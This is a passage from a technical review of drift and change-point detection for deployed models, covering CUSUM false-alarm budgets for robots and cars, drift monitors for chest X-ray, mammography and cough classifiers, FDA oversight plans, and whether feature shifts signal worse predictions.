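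Kang and Seo set the threshold at each site from the first two minutes of normal driving, choosing the lowest value that the sum would cross no more than ten times an hour. But one crossing in two minutes is already a rate of 30 an hour, so any limit below 30 gives the same threshold, just above the highest value in those two minutes. If each later two-minute stretch were an independent draw from the same conditions, the resulting rate would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and about 30 an hour. The actual rates were closer to ten than this would predict, perhaps partly by luck, and two sites exceeded the limit.

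Continually updating the reference data would again cause it to absorb changed data. *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2026) also reports this problem for CUSUM in swarms of small robots.

Kang and Seo also applied other alarm rules to the same hazard score. The overall rates combine the five sites.

| Alarm rule | Events detected, of 142 | False alarms per hour, overall | Range across sites |
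|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 | 9.4 | 7.3 to 12.9 |
| Single-frame threshold | 53 | 10.8 | 0 to 17.8 |
| EWMA (weight 0.3) | 37 | 10.2 | 5.7 to 15.9 |
| Sum over eight frames | 26 | 9.4 | 5.7 to 14.7 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 | 8.5 | 2.4 to 19.6 |

CUSUM's lead over the EWMA is surprising, because the two perform almost equally on bell-curve data. Hazard scores from normal driving are far from a bell curve. About 3% exceed CUSUM's allowance of three robust standard deviations, compared with 0.1% for a bell curve. The allowance helps CUSUM ignore small fluctuations and recover after a spike. Tuning may also explain some of the gap, since Kang and Seo chose CUSUM's allowance by cross-validation and list only one weight for the EWMA. The martingale's poor result may come from the wealth it loses in normal driving.

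### Simulated, recorded and live tests

The braking experiment simulated the traffic and the rain and stopped each run at the alarm, so the results don't show whether the car could still have avoided the collision. The forecasting studies used recordings of real traffic with artificial changes, and no car acted on the forecasts.

The off-road study has the most realistic evidence, with real terrain and hazards that made a supervisor intervene. At Sites I and II, the robot drove itself with the alarm attached. At the other three sites, Kang and Seo reconstructed the planned path from where the human driver went next, information a live alarm would not have. At Sites I and II alone, the alarm detected 44 of 61 events, compared with 20 for the best alternative. The alarm never altered the robot's commands, so the study did not test whether it can prevent accidents.

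Luo and colleagues also used real hardware, a docking robot, but with artificial damage. Almansour and Tonguz used stored aerial photographs rather than a flying drone.

None of these studies involved a commercial fleet. Tesla's visibility warnings run in customers' cars, but their algorithm is unknown, so they are not evidence for or against change-point detection.

Recent work on robot control networks has started to examine what an alarm achieves. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a robot to an earlier state and measures whether an intervention from there would still save the task. It concludes that researchers should judge a monitor together with the intervention it triggers, because predicting failure well is not enough. *EgoOddball* (2026) warns that failure monitors can look better than they are when the length of an attempt depends on its outcome. For example, if successful attempts end early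 and failed ones continue until a time limit, even a monitor that has learned nothing about failure has more time to raise an alarm in the failed ones.

### How many false alarms a moving machine can afford

Ten false alarms an hour may be tolerable on Kang and Seo's routes because hazards were common there. The robot met 142 events in about three and a half hours of normal driving, so 73% of alarms were genuine. On easier ground with one event an hour, the same detector would give about 0.6 genuine and 9.4 false alarms an hour, so only 6% would be genuine.

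The time needed to respond to an alarm matters as much as this percentage. If each robot raises 9.4 false alarms an hour and a remote operator needs a minute to check each one, six robots would keep one person busy for 56 minutes of every hour. Suppose, though, that recovering an overturned robot takes two hours and that acting on a genuine alarm prevents an overturn half of the time. Each genuine alarm then saves an hour on average, which is the time needed to check 60 false alarms. The system therefore saves at least as much time as it uses if each robot raises a genuine alarm at least once every 6.4 hours.

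A car on a public road needs a much stricter limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues describe how a wrong forecast could make a car brake suddenly on a highway and cause a rear-end collision. A false alarm that triggers hard braking would create the same danger. If a dangerous camera fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and at least one alarm in five should be genuine, the car can have at most one false alarm per 250 hours.

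In theory, such a limit delays detection only slightly. For a one-sigma shift on a camera with independent frames, going from ten false alarms an hour to one per 250 hours lengthens CUSUM's delay from about 0.6 seconds to 1.1. But at the three sites where the robot was driven remotely, the alarm caught 51% of events at about ten false alarms an hour, about 30% at six and only 15% at just under three. A hazard lasts only a few seconds before someone intervenes, so a higher threshold often prevents the alarm rather than slightly delaying it. Allowing more false alarms helps only up to a point, since detection at these sites levelled off at about 60%.

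One way around this is to match the response to the strength of the evidence by using several alarm levels, which Guo and colleagues suggest as future work. Crossing a low threshold could make the car slow down gently or rely more on radar, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Crossing a much higher one could make it stop or hand over to a driver. Each level would have its own limit on false alarms.

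Alarms about harmless changes also use up the budget. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, simulated a cart that balances a pole and changed the pole's mass and other conditions. In many cases the movements became very unlike those in training, but the controller still kept the pole upright. They therefore prefer to predict the system's next movements and raise an alarm only if these would break a stated safety rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles. This avoids some unnecessary alarms, but the method assumes that the monitor knows the positions of the vehicle and all obstacles without error, which would not be true with a muddy camera.

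A strict false-alarm budget is also hard to verify. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 8 of a real robot's 11 failures at a stove task, with 1 false alarm in 8 successful attempts. With so few attempts, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. For the car, showing with 95% confidence that false alarms average no more than one per 250 hours would take about 750 hours of normal driving with no false alarms.

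## Medical imaging, 2022 to 2026

Hospitals usually have more time than cars to respond to an alarm. If a chest X-ray classifier starts making more errors on Monday, an alarm on Thursday can still prevent most of the harm, and staff can check it before switching anything off. The images come in daily batches, like parts in a factory, and images of different patients are closer to independent than neighbouring video frames are. Zamzmi and colleagues point out that hospitals had already adopted control charts for surgery and neonatal intensive care.

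With 100 independent images a day, the standard deviation of the daily average score is a tenth of that for a single image. A two-sided CUSUM on these averages, with the textbook settings $k=0.5$ and $h=5$, gives a false alarm about once every 15 months. It takes about ten days to detect a shift of a tenth of the single-image standard deviation. Weekends can make these figures inaccurate, because emergency patients then make up more of the batch.

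Hospitals often get correct answers late, since a biopsy or follow-up scan can take weeks or months, so many monitors use the model's inputs or outputs instead. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) list several causes of drift, including new scanners, modified imaging protocols, changes in how common a disease is, and clinicians coming to rely on a model too much or too little.

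### Several measurements in one number

Soin, Merkow and colleagues presented *CheXstray*, an early drift monitor for chest X-ray models, in 2022. According to Luis and colleagues, it uses the technical and patient information stored with each image, the model's predicted probabilities, and features from a variational autoencoder. It compares values from a sliding window of recent data with reference data, puts the distances on a common scale and combines them into one measure of drift.

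The common scale is necessary because a distance between age distributions and a distance between image features have different units. A simple way to combine them is

$$D_t = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{d_{i,t} - m_i}{s_i},$$

where $d_{i,t}$ is the distance for measurement $i$ in the current window, $m_i$ and $s_i$ are its mean and standard deviation in normal operation, and $w_i$ is its weight.

The combined measure can hide a large change in one measurement, as can a single distance score for many features. Suppose the monitor averages 20 independent, standardized measurements with equal weights, and a new scanner raises one of them by four standard deviations. The average rises by 0.2, which is less than its normal standard deviation of 0.22. A separate chart for that measurement would catch the change almost at once.

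### Following a mammography model's specificity

In 2024, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, several of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), applied CUSUM directly to model performance in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They first simulated normally distributed daily performance values with a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean that fell from 0.86 to 0.83, a shift of 0.6 standard deviations.

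The usual allowance of half the shift would be $k=0.3$, but the experiments used only 0.6 and 1. The last column of the table gives the detection delay for $k=0.3$ at the same false-alarm rate, estimated with Siegmund's formula.

| Allowance and limit | Days between false alarms | Delay | Estimated delay with $k=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0.6$, $h=4$ | 404 | 26.5 days | 22 days |
| $k=0.6$, $h=5$ | 1,251 | 37.2 days | 29 days |
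| $k=1$, $h=4$ | 8,197 | 184 days | 39 days |
| $k=1$, $h=5$ | 62,519 | 424 days | 50 days |

The long delays at the bottom of the table therefore come mostly from an allowance that suits a much larger shift.

They then replaced the simulated figure with the accuracy of a small neural network on artificial data, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC also fell from 0.86 to 0.83. The delays stayed within about 10% of the theory for normal distributions, but with $k=1$ and $h=4$ false alarms came every 1,038 days instead of every 8,197. False alarms depend on rare extreme values, which a normal distribution may approximate poorly even if it describes typical days well. It is harder to explain why, with $k=0.6$, raising the limit from 4 to 5 lengthened the interval only from 468 days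 to 474.

The last experiment used real mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset and a model that had won a public cancer-detection challenge. Prathapan and colleagues monitored specificity (the share of cancer-free cases the model correctly calls negative) because the dataset contained too few cancers to track sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds). Each simulated day had 100 exams. After 60 days, they began denoising the images with a median filter, as a clinic might do without telling the model's maker. Specificity rose from 0.837 to 0.876, an increase of about 1.6 daily standard deviations.

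| Allowance and limit | Days between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| $k=0.5$, $h=4$ | 285 | 3.1 days |
| $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | 990 | 4.1 days |
| $k=1$, $h=4$ | 14,979 | 7.1 days |
| $k=1$, $h=5$ | No false alarms | 8.9 days |

CUSUM detected the change quickly here, but its false-alarm figures are uncertain. The 1,000 runs contained 60,000 days before the change, so an interval of 14,979 days between false alarms is based on only about four alarms. Each run also drew nearly all of its 12,000 exams from the same 12,800 patients. If a run's early days contain many easy exams, fewer are left for later days, which keeps the sum closer to zero than in a hospital that keeps receiving new patients. This may be why the first setting gave a false alarm every 285 days, when theory predicts one about every 169 days for independent, normally distributed data.

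The alarm also came after an apparent improvement in specificity, which rises whenever a model calls fewer cancer-free images suspicious, even if it also misses more cancers. Because the experiment included only cancer-free exams, it can't show whether denoising also hid tumours. A hospital would need to track sensitivity too, but cancers are so rare in screening that a sensitivity chart would take much longer to signal a change.

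Prathapan and colleagues note that the chart needs an initial period of normal operation to estimate the mean and standard deviation. If that period lasted sixty days, the estimated mean would typically be off by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to make false alarms much more frequent.

### A few wrong images a day

Zamzmi and colleagues, in the other 2024 study with FDA authors, needed no diagnoses during monitoring. They wanted to detect images that a model was not designed for, such as CT slices in the wrong orientation. A network extracted features from each image, and the image's score was the cosine similarity between its features and the average features of the training images. They averaged the scores of 100 images each day and monitored the daily averages with a three-sigma chart and a CUSUM.

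In the CT simulation, the intended images were axial slices, which cut across the body. For the first 30 days, 0–1% of slices had another orientation, and then the share rose to 3–5%. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34, the fourth day at the higher rate, but most later days fell just inside its limits. A staff member checking that chart a week later could have taken day 34 for a chance result, whereas the CUSUM kept moving further from zero.

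The three-sigma rule worked much better on single images, catching 98.5% of the wrongly oriented slices. Averaging weakens the signal because about 96 of the 100 daily slices are still normal. But the rule also flagged 11.6% of the axial slices, so the expected daily count of flagged slices would rise only from about 12 to 15, or roughly one standard deviation. A hospital that counted flagged slices would still need a CUSUM to detect the change quickly.

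In the journal version of their chest X-ray simulation, the share of other kinds of image, such as CT scans and bone X-rays, rose to 2–4%. CUSUM detected this on day 31, the first day of the change. The three-sigma chart again had difficulty detecting the change, although several days came close to its lower limit. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest adding a rule that raises an alarm when two of three consecutive days fall beyond two standard deviations.

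The two simulations also differed in what the network had learned. For CT, the training data included labelled slices in the wrong orientations, the same change the network would later have to detect. For chest X-rays, the network learned only to separate healthy from abnormal X-rays. The chest X-ray result is therefore better evidence that a monitor can catch a change its designers did not foresee, though bone X-rays look very different from chest X-rays.

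In a harder test, Zamzmi and colleagues mixed children's chest X-rays into a stream of adult ones, so that children made up 3–5% of each day's images after the change. CUSUM detected the change quickly but had also raised false alarms beforehand. The researchers suggest that the false alarms arose partly because the children's collection includes patients up to age 18, whose X-rays can resemble those of adults. That resemblance would better explain missed children than false alarms. Limits that fitted the adult images poorly are a more likely cause. In the same task, the rule for single images flagged about 15% of adult X-rays, while three-sigma limits on a bell curve should flag only 0.3%.

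The children's images also came from a different source than the adult ones. A difference in hospital or equipment, rather than the patients' age, could therefore have triggered the alarm, and Zamzmi and colleagues warn against assuming a cause.

All these changes were simulated, and each delay was measured on a single artificial stream, so luck may have affected the results. The CT simulation also treated slices as independent. One abdominal scan can contain 100 slices or more, so a real day's batch of 100 could come from a single patient, and a scan in the wrong orientation would probably add dozens of odd slices at once. Such a burst would be easier to notice than a steady 4%, but grouping slices by patient would also make the daily averages vary more in normal operation.

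### Cough recordings during the pandemic

Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2024), in *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data*, used audio instead of images, but their data had real dates and came from a period of rapid change. They trained a network to recognise COVID-19 from coughs, using the earliest 70% of the recordings in two public collections, then monitored the remaining 30% in windows of 7 or 10 days.

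For each window, the method computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the features of new and earlier coughs. A modified CUSUM added up the relative increases in MMD from one window to the next. On one dataset, COVID-19 Sounds, it ignored increases of up to 20% and raised an alarm once the excess added up to 50%. If MMD doubles from one window to the next, the excess is 80%, which raises an alarm immediately.

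The modification removes one of CUSUM's main strengths, its ability to detect slow drift. If MMD rises by 15% in every window, it is four times as large after ten windows, but no single increase exceeds the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. An ordinary CUSUM on the MMD values themselves would catch this.

Ganitidis and colleagues chose the settings by testing how well alarms matched windows in which the model's accuracy had fallen below its earlier level. They could choose from more than 5,000 combinations of window length, overlap, kernel and CUSUM settings, not counting the minimum number of recordings, which they also varied. For COVID-19 Sounds, the best combination detected two thirds of the windows with reduced accuracy and gave no false alarms. These rates and the overall accuracy of 80% are consistent with a test on only five windows. With so many combinations and so few windows,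 some would score well by chance.

When each alarm led to retraining without new labels, the monitor raised five alarms on the later data in COVID-19 Sounds and four in the other collection, COSWARA. Retraining often raised accuracy, but in COSWARA accuracy fell for at least one window after each of the first three alarms. Retraining with labels for selected new recordings worked better. An automatic response to an alarm can therefore do harm, particularly if nobody has labels to check the new model.

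The share of recordings from infected people rose between the earlier and later periods, from 43% to 64% in COVID-19 Sounds and from 12% to 80% in COSWARA. Some alarms may have been caused by this change in who sent recordings rather than by a change in how COVID-19 coughs sound. The data contained no long stable period from which to estimate the monitor's false alarm rate.

### FAMOS at two UK hospital trusts

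In September 2026, Luis and colleagues described FAMOS, which monitors commercial products that a hospital can't modify. They installed it at two large UK hospital trusts and ran two chest X-ray products on stored images, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. The images stayed at their own sites, and only summary results went to a central dashboard. On average, a result appeared there 20 seconds after the image entered the system.

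The system monitored the images, the products' findings and how often human readers agreed with them. For the images, Luis and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a pretrained network for radiology, and reduced its features to 27 principal components (the combinations of features that vary most). They then calculated Hotelling's $T^2$ for each image,

$$T^2 = (z-\bar z)^\top S^{-1}(z-\bar z),$$

where $z$ is the list of 27 component scores, $\bar z$ is their average and $S$ is their covariance matrix. For a single image, this is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the average that accounts for how much the components vary and how they are correlated. If the components are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, $T^2$ is simply the sum of the 27 squared differences from the average.

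A typical image then has a $T^2$ of about 27, and the limit was 53.3. An image that is ordinary on 26 components and five standard deviations from average on the last one scores about $26 + 25 = 51$, just below the limit. Other distance scores can also miss a large deviation in a single component.

Luis and colleagues set the limit, 53.3, using 1,000 random resamples of the same images. For each resample, they found the value that 10% of the images exceeded, then chose a high value among the 1,000 results as the limit. This procedure will therefore flag slightly under 10% of the images whether or not anything has changed. It flagged 78 of 898 (8.7%). If the features were normally distributed, only about two images would exceed the limit, so extreme values are much more common in these features than in a normal distribution.

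Most of the flagged images had visible problems. Luis and colleagues counted poor positioning in 43, implants or medical devices in 16 and artefacts in 12, with some images in more than one group. They report problems in 90% of flagged images, but their counts are out of 66 images, which is 85% of the 78 flagged. They do not report how common the same problems were in unflagged images. The result suggests that $T^2$ can help staff find images to repeat, but $T^2$ is a test for single outliers, and they did not test whether the rate of outliers changed over time.

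### Adjusting CUSUM for the patient

The products' findings need a different kind of chart, because some patients are much more likely than others to have a given finding. If a hospital starts to receive more elderly patients, a product should report more calcified arteries, but an ordinary CUSUM would flag the increase as drift.

A risk-adjusted CUSUM compares each result with the probability expected for that patient. Luis and colleagues estimated this probability, $p$, from age and sex, using logistic regression on an initial set of X-rays. The chart then tests whether the odds of a positive result, $p/(1-p)$, have changed by a factor $R$. If $y$ is 1 when the product reports the finding and 0 when it does not, the log-likelihood ratio is

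$$\ell = y\log R - \log(1-p+Rp), \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t).$$

One sum used $R=2$ to detect too many positive results and another used $R=0.5$ to detect too few.

Suppose the product has an expected probability of 30% of reporting a calcified aortic arch in an 80-year-old man. The odds of a positive result are $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$. If these odds have doubled to 0.86, the probability of a positive result is 46%. A positive result is then $0.46/0.30 = 1.54$ times as likely as before the change, so it adds $\log 1.54 = 0.43$ to the sum for too many findings. A negative result is $0.54/0.70 = 0.77$ times as likely, so it subtracts 0.26.

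The same finding in a young woman with an expected probability of 2% would be more surprising. The table gives the amounts for both patients.

| Expected probability | Result | Sum for doubled odds | Sum for halved odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Positive | +0.43 | −0.53 |
| 30% | Negative | −0.26 | +0.16 |
| 2% | Positive | +0.67 | −0.68 |
| 2% | Negative | −0.02 | +0.01 |

Drift in a rare finding takes many patients to detect, because a negative result from a patient who was unlikely to have the finding provides almost no information about drift. Suppose the alarm threshold allows a 5% chance of a false alarm over 898 X-rays. By Siegmund's approximation, detecting a doubling of the odds takes roughly 90 patients if each has an expected probability of 30%, and more than 300 if each has 2%.

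Luis and colleagues set such a limit for every finding by simulating 5,000 runs without a change and choosing the value that about 5% of them crossed. At the first site, four findings crossed their limits. One product reported more cases of diffuse upper airspace opacity than expected, and fewer of aortic arch calcification and of an unfolded aorta. The other reported more mediastinal masses than expected.

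It is difficult to tell how many of these four signals were real. Each product reports many findings, and each finding had two charts, one for each direction. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance, but they neither state the number of charts nor correct for it. With 20 independent charts, four or more false signals would occur less than 2% of the time, but with 80, four would be expected on average.

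Errors in the expected probabilities can also cause signals. In an initial set of 300 X-rays, a finding with a true rate of 2% appears six times on average, but four times is also quite likely. The fitted rate would then be 1.3%, and later results at the true rate would look as though the odds had risen by half. Simulations that treat the fitted probability as exact ignore this error.

Even a real signal would show only that the product's positive rate had changed. Airspace opacities can become more common during an outbreak of pneumonia, and the adjustment for age and sex does not account for that. The stored images were also selected to balance age, sex, season and other characteristics, so their mix differed from what a hospital receives day to day.

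The 5% limit applies to one run of the study's length, which a hospital with 100 X-rays a day would complete in nine days. Permanent monitoring would need higher limits, which would delay detection somewhat.

### Agreement between readers and the products

To detect automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of one's own judgement, Luis and colleagues had four readers at each site review 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months. For each image, the readers accepted or rejected everything the product had reported. Agreement with the product did not rise at the first site, but at the second, in their regression model, it rose from about 70% to just over 80% (p = 0.02).

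They also ran a cumulative sum for each reader, using 70% agreement as the expected rate at the second site. None of the eight sums crossed its limits. This is compatible with the regression result, because the regression combines four readers while each sum uses only one. A reader who followed the average trend would accept about 12 more of the 180 images than expected. The chance variation in that number is about 6, so such a reader could easily stay inside the limits.

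Rising agreement could mean the readers had become less careful or had learned when to trust the product. The study had no independent ground truth to distinguish these explanations. The first site's readers were experienced radiographers with dedicated sessions, whereas the second site's were trainee radiologists who reviewed images alongside their clinical duties.

The second site's results for images and findings are missing because FAMOS kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract them after that. A hospital that wants to investigate a slow change months later would have the same problem, so Luis and colleagues recommend longer storage.

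FAMOS is part of a commercial platform from Newton's Tree, which employs some of the study's authors. The study's evidence supports the claim that the software can run inside hospitals and return results quickly, but it does not establish how well the software detects drift. The study used old images, did not introduce a known change and did not test any response to a signal.

### What hospitals and regulators are setting up

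Some hospitals and imaging companies already run monitors in daily practice. Luis and colleagues cite a programme at the Mayo Clinic that checks usage, failures, data drift and user feedback at daily, weekly and yearly intervals. Stanford's programme also covers the effects of its AI systems, and the diagnostics company Unilabs tracks technical reliability and how readers interact with the products.

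US regulators have less information about how these products perform across the country. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) covers the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Hospitals therefore start monitoring most products without good evidence of how they affect patients.

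ECRI (2026), a US healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor AI-enabled medical devices in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of hospitals will contribute 12 months of data for public dashboards and evaluation reports. Recruitment will continue until March 2027, so results will take some time.

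ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the project in November as developing a framework for evaluating devices over time. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use. Without that decision, a hospital may keep using a faulty device even after a fast and accurate alarm. Separately, ECRI has extended its network for reporting medical device problems to include errors involving AI. These reports can explain what went wrong in a particular case, but they depend on someone noticing the error.

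The FDA is still deciding what to ask of manufacturers. In September 2025, it requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The request covered detecting changes in both inputs and outputs (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). The FDA also asked which tools and processes support monitoring and how to divide the work between people and automation (Covington, *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The request itself created no new expectations for manufacturers (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025).

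The replies disagreed about how much new regulation is necessary. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that two manufacturers' associations argue that existing quality-management rules are sufficient and that AI needs no separate monitoring framework. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association asked for monitoring proportionate to risk and better reporting of AI-specific problems.

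Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA aims to finalise by autumn 2027 its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. The agency first published a draft in January 2025. Neither the request for comments nor the announced plans for ECRI's project prescribe CUSUM or any other statistical test. FDA scientists co-wrote both 2024 studies of CUSUM, but these research papers place no requirements on manufacturers or hospitals.

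## Whether a detected change means worse predictions, 2021 to 2026

Most monitors tested on cars, robots and medical images raise an alarm when the data change, whether or not the model has started making more mistakes. Some researchers want this early warning because correct labels come late or never. Others want an alarm only when predictions get worse, because staff who keep investigating harmless changes will eventually ignore the monitor.

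### The case for each kind of alarm

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, argue for monitoring a model's inputs as well as its performance. If a diagnosis takes three months to confirm, a hospital that monitors only errors learns of a fault three months late. The hospital can also use a drift alarm to decide when to pay for new labels.

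An error rate measured from labels can also be misleading when the patients change. In an example from Kore and colleagues, 90% of a hospital's patients are men, so staff check a triage model each month on 90 men and 10 women. The model gives false alerts for 7 of the men and 2 of the women, or 9% overall. If the hospital's patients later become 90% women but the monthly sample stays the same, the measured rate is still 9%, while the true rate is about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't match its counts.) Monitoring the model's inputs would show that the sample no longer represents the patients.

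The opposing argument starts from the fact that a detector with enough data will find any change, however small. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (Heinrichs, 2023) gives the example of accuracy falling from 95% to 94.9%, which hardly justifies retraining. A CUSUM on the driving camera that allows one false alarm a day would need about 1.4 million labelled frames to detect that drop. Unlabelled scores are much easier to collect, and a shift in them of a hundredth of a standard deviation would trigger an alarm in less than three hours.

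Large changes can be harmless too. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, overlaid with zigzag lines, or moved within the frame. People can easily see all three changes. Only moving the digits, which looks like the mildest change, consistently raised the error rate by more than the limit of ten percentage points.

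The same kind of change can raise or lower a model's error rate, depending on its direction. If a classifier makes errors on 12% of children and 4% of adults, raising the share of children from 25% to 50% increases its overall error rate from 6% to 8%. Lowering the share to zero reduces the error rate to 4%. In a simulation of gradual changes in class frequencies, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that conformal martingales behaved similarly whether or not the drift was harmful, even though they used scores based on the true labels.

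### How features can move without changing the output

There is a geometric reason why feature monitoring detects harmless changes. The final layer of a typical classifier turns a list of features $h$ into outputs by computing

$$z = Wh + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of constants. If a change $\delta$ in the features satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then $W(h+\delta)+b = Wh+b$, so the outputs stay exactly the same. All such changes together form the null space of $W$.

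Take a network with two features and one output, $z = 2h_1 - h_2$, which a standard formula converts to a probability.

| Features $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output $z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 73% |
| (2, 3) | 1 | 73% |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 99.8% |

The second and third rows are equally far from the first, so a monitor that measures distance between features gives them the same score. But moving from (1, 1) to (2, 3) does not change the prediction, because the effects of the two increases cancel. If dirt on a lens moved every frame's features by (1, 2), a feature monitor could correctly report a large change while every prediction stayed the same.

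In real networks, features can change in far more directions without affecting the outputs. With 1,024 features and five outputs, the null space has at least 1,019 dimensions. If a change pointed in a random direction, on average 5/1,024 of its squared length, or about 0.5%, would lie in directions that affect the outputs.

The argument applies only to the outputs of that final layer. The change may still affect another program that uses the same features, or a new final layer after an update.

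### Feature and output alarms on chest X-rays

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested whether a detected change means worse predictions, using two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier has 1,024 features, and the study tracked its outputs for five findings, such as an enlarged heart. The researchers altered the images in ten ways, including changing the brightness, blurring, rotating and covering the centre. They applied each alteration at three levels, which gave 30 conditions per classifier.

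The feature monitor reduced the 1,024 features to 64 principal components, and the output monitor used the five raw outputs. Both compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images, using an approximate maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of classifier and condition, and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised an alarm in about 5% of tests.

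The null-space test changed the stored features directly, by three amounts for each classifier, in a direction chosen so that none of the classifier's 18 outputs would change, including those the study did not otherwise use. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the output monitor in none. Since the images and labels were the same, the alarms could not reflect a loss of accuracy.

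Ordinary image damage was less extreme than the six artificial cases. In a typical condition, about 13% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that affected the five outputs, roughly 26 times the share expected for a random direction. The other 87% had no effect on them. The artificial cases therefore prove that harmless feature alarms are possible, but not how often a hospital would get one.

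Output monitoring is sometimes more sensitive than feature monitoring. Badea and colleagues also moved the features by the smallest amount that would add the same value to all five outputs. In two further networks, the output monitor detected all four of the larger such changes, which made the probabilities less accurate, while the feature monitor detected none. A feature monitor can miss a small movement in a direction that affects the outputs because the features ordinarily vary in hundreds of other directions.

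### Which signal predicted which harm

An alarm is more useful if its size indicates how much performance loss to expect. Badea and colleagues fitted a simple formula relating each signal to the performance loss for nine kinds of image change and one classifier, then used it to predict the loss for the tenth kind with the other classifier. They repeated this for every combination. The table shows the prediction error divided by the error from always guessing the average loss, so values below 1 are better than guessing the average.

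| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average probability | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the rates at which the findings occur. AUC measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, and F1 combines missed cases and false positives at a fixed threshold.

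The shift in average probability was the best predictor for the first two measures and worse than guessing for the other two. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every raw output changes the probabilities but not their ranking, so AUC stays the same. The feature monitor was the best predictor for AUC, but only barely better than MMD on the probabilities. The planned statistical tests covered only the Brier score comparisons. In those tests, three output-based signals beat both simple baselines, and neither feature signal did.

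Both classifiers fell short of the study's planned accuracy requirement, an average AUC of at least 0.75, reaching only 0.733 and 0.714. Badea and colleagues kept them, disclosed the decision and narrowed their claims. The null-space result does not depend on accuracy, but the ranking of signals might. The two further networks reached 0.765 and 0.772 and gave the same null-space result, but their feature signals also predicted Brier losses better than guessing.

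The study tested separate batches and not a continuous stream, so it has no detection delays or average run lengths.

### X-rays before and during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues studied real changes over time, using a classifier for 14 findings and 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. Their monitor combined features from an autoencoder with the classifier's outputs. Each test used MMD to compare 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

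The monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUC hardly changed. Supporters of early warning can argue that performance monitoring missed an obvious change in the patients, while opponents can reply that the alarm came late and that the classifier was still working, judged by average AUC.

However, the stable AUC is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The 14 labels describe general findings such as pneumonia, not COVID-19 itself, so the classifier could keep its AUC without recognising the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such software too. An average can also hide a problem with one finding. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, average performance changed by less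 than 3%, but the F1 scores of some individual findings changed more.

Early warning also required many images. With samples of 4,000, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when the increase reached 30%. With samples of 500, it never detected an increase in the share of men at the usual 5% significance level, even at the largest shift tested.

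Under these artificial shifts, a monitor using only the classifier's outputs was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. The gap was much larger in Badea and colleagues' study, perhaps because a new mix of patients changes which findings the classifier reports, while a slight rotation or change in brightness often does not.

### Tracking errors with labels

Several methods try to measure harm more directly. They differ mainly in how many labels they need and what they assume.

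| Method | Labels during operation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the error rate | Yes, possibly late | Labelled examples are representative and independent |
| Combining labels with predicted labels | A few | The few labelled examples are representative and independent |
| Alarm beyond a tolerated deviation | Yes for accuracy, no for confidence | Quality changes smoothly |
| Learned error estimator | None, but many beforehand | Easy images do not start to look difficult |
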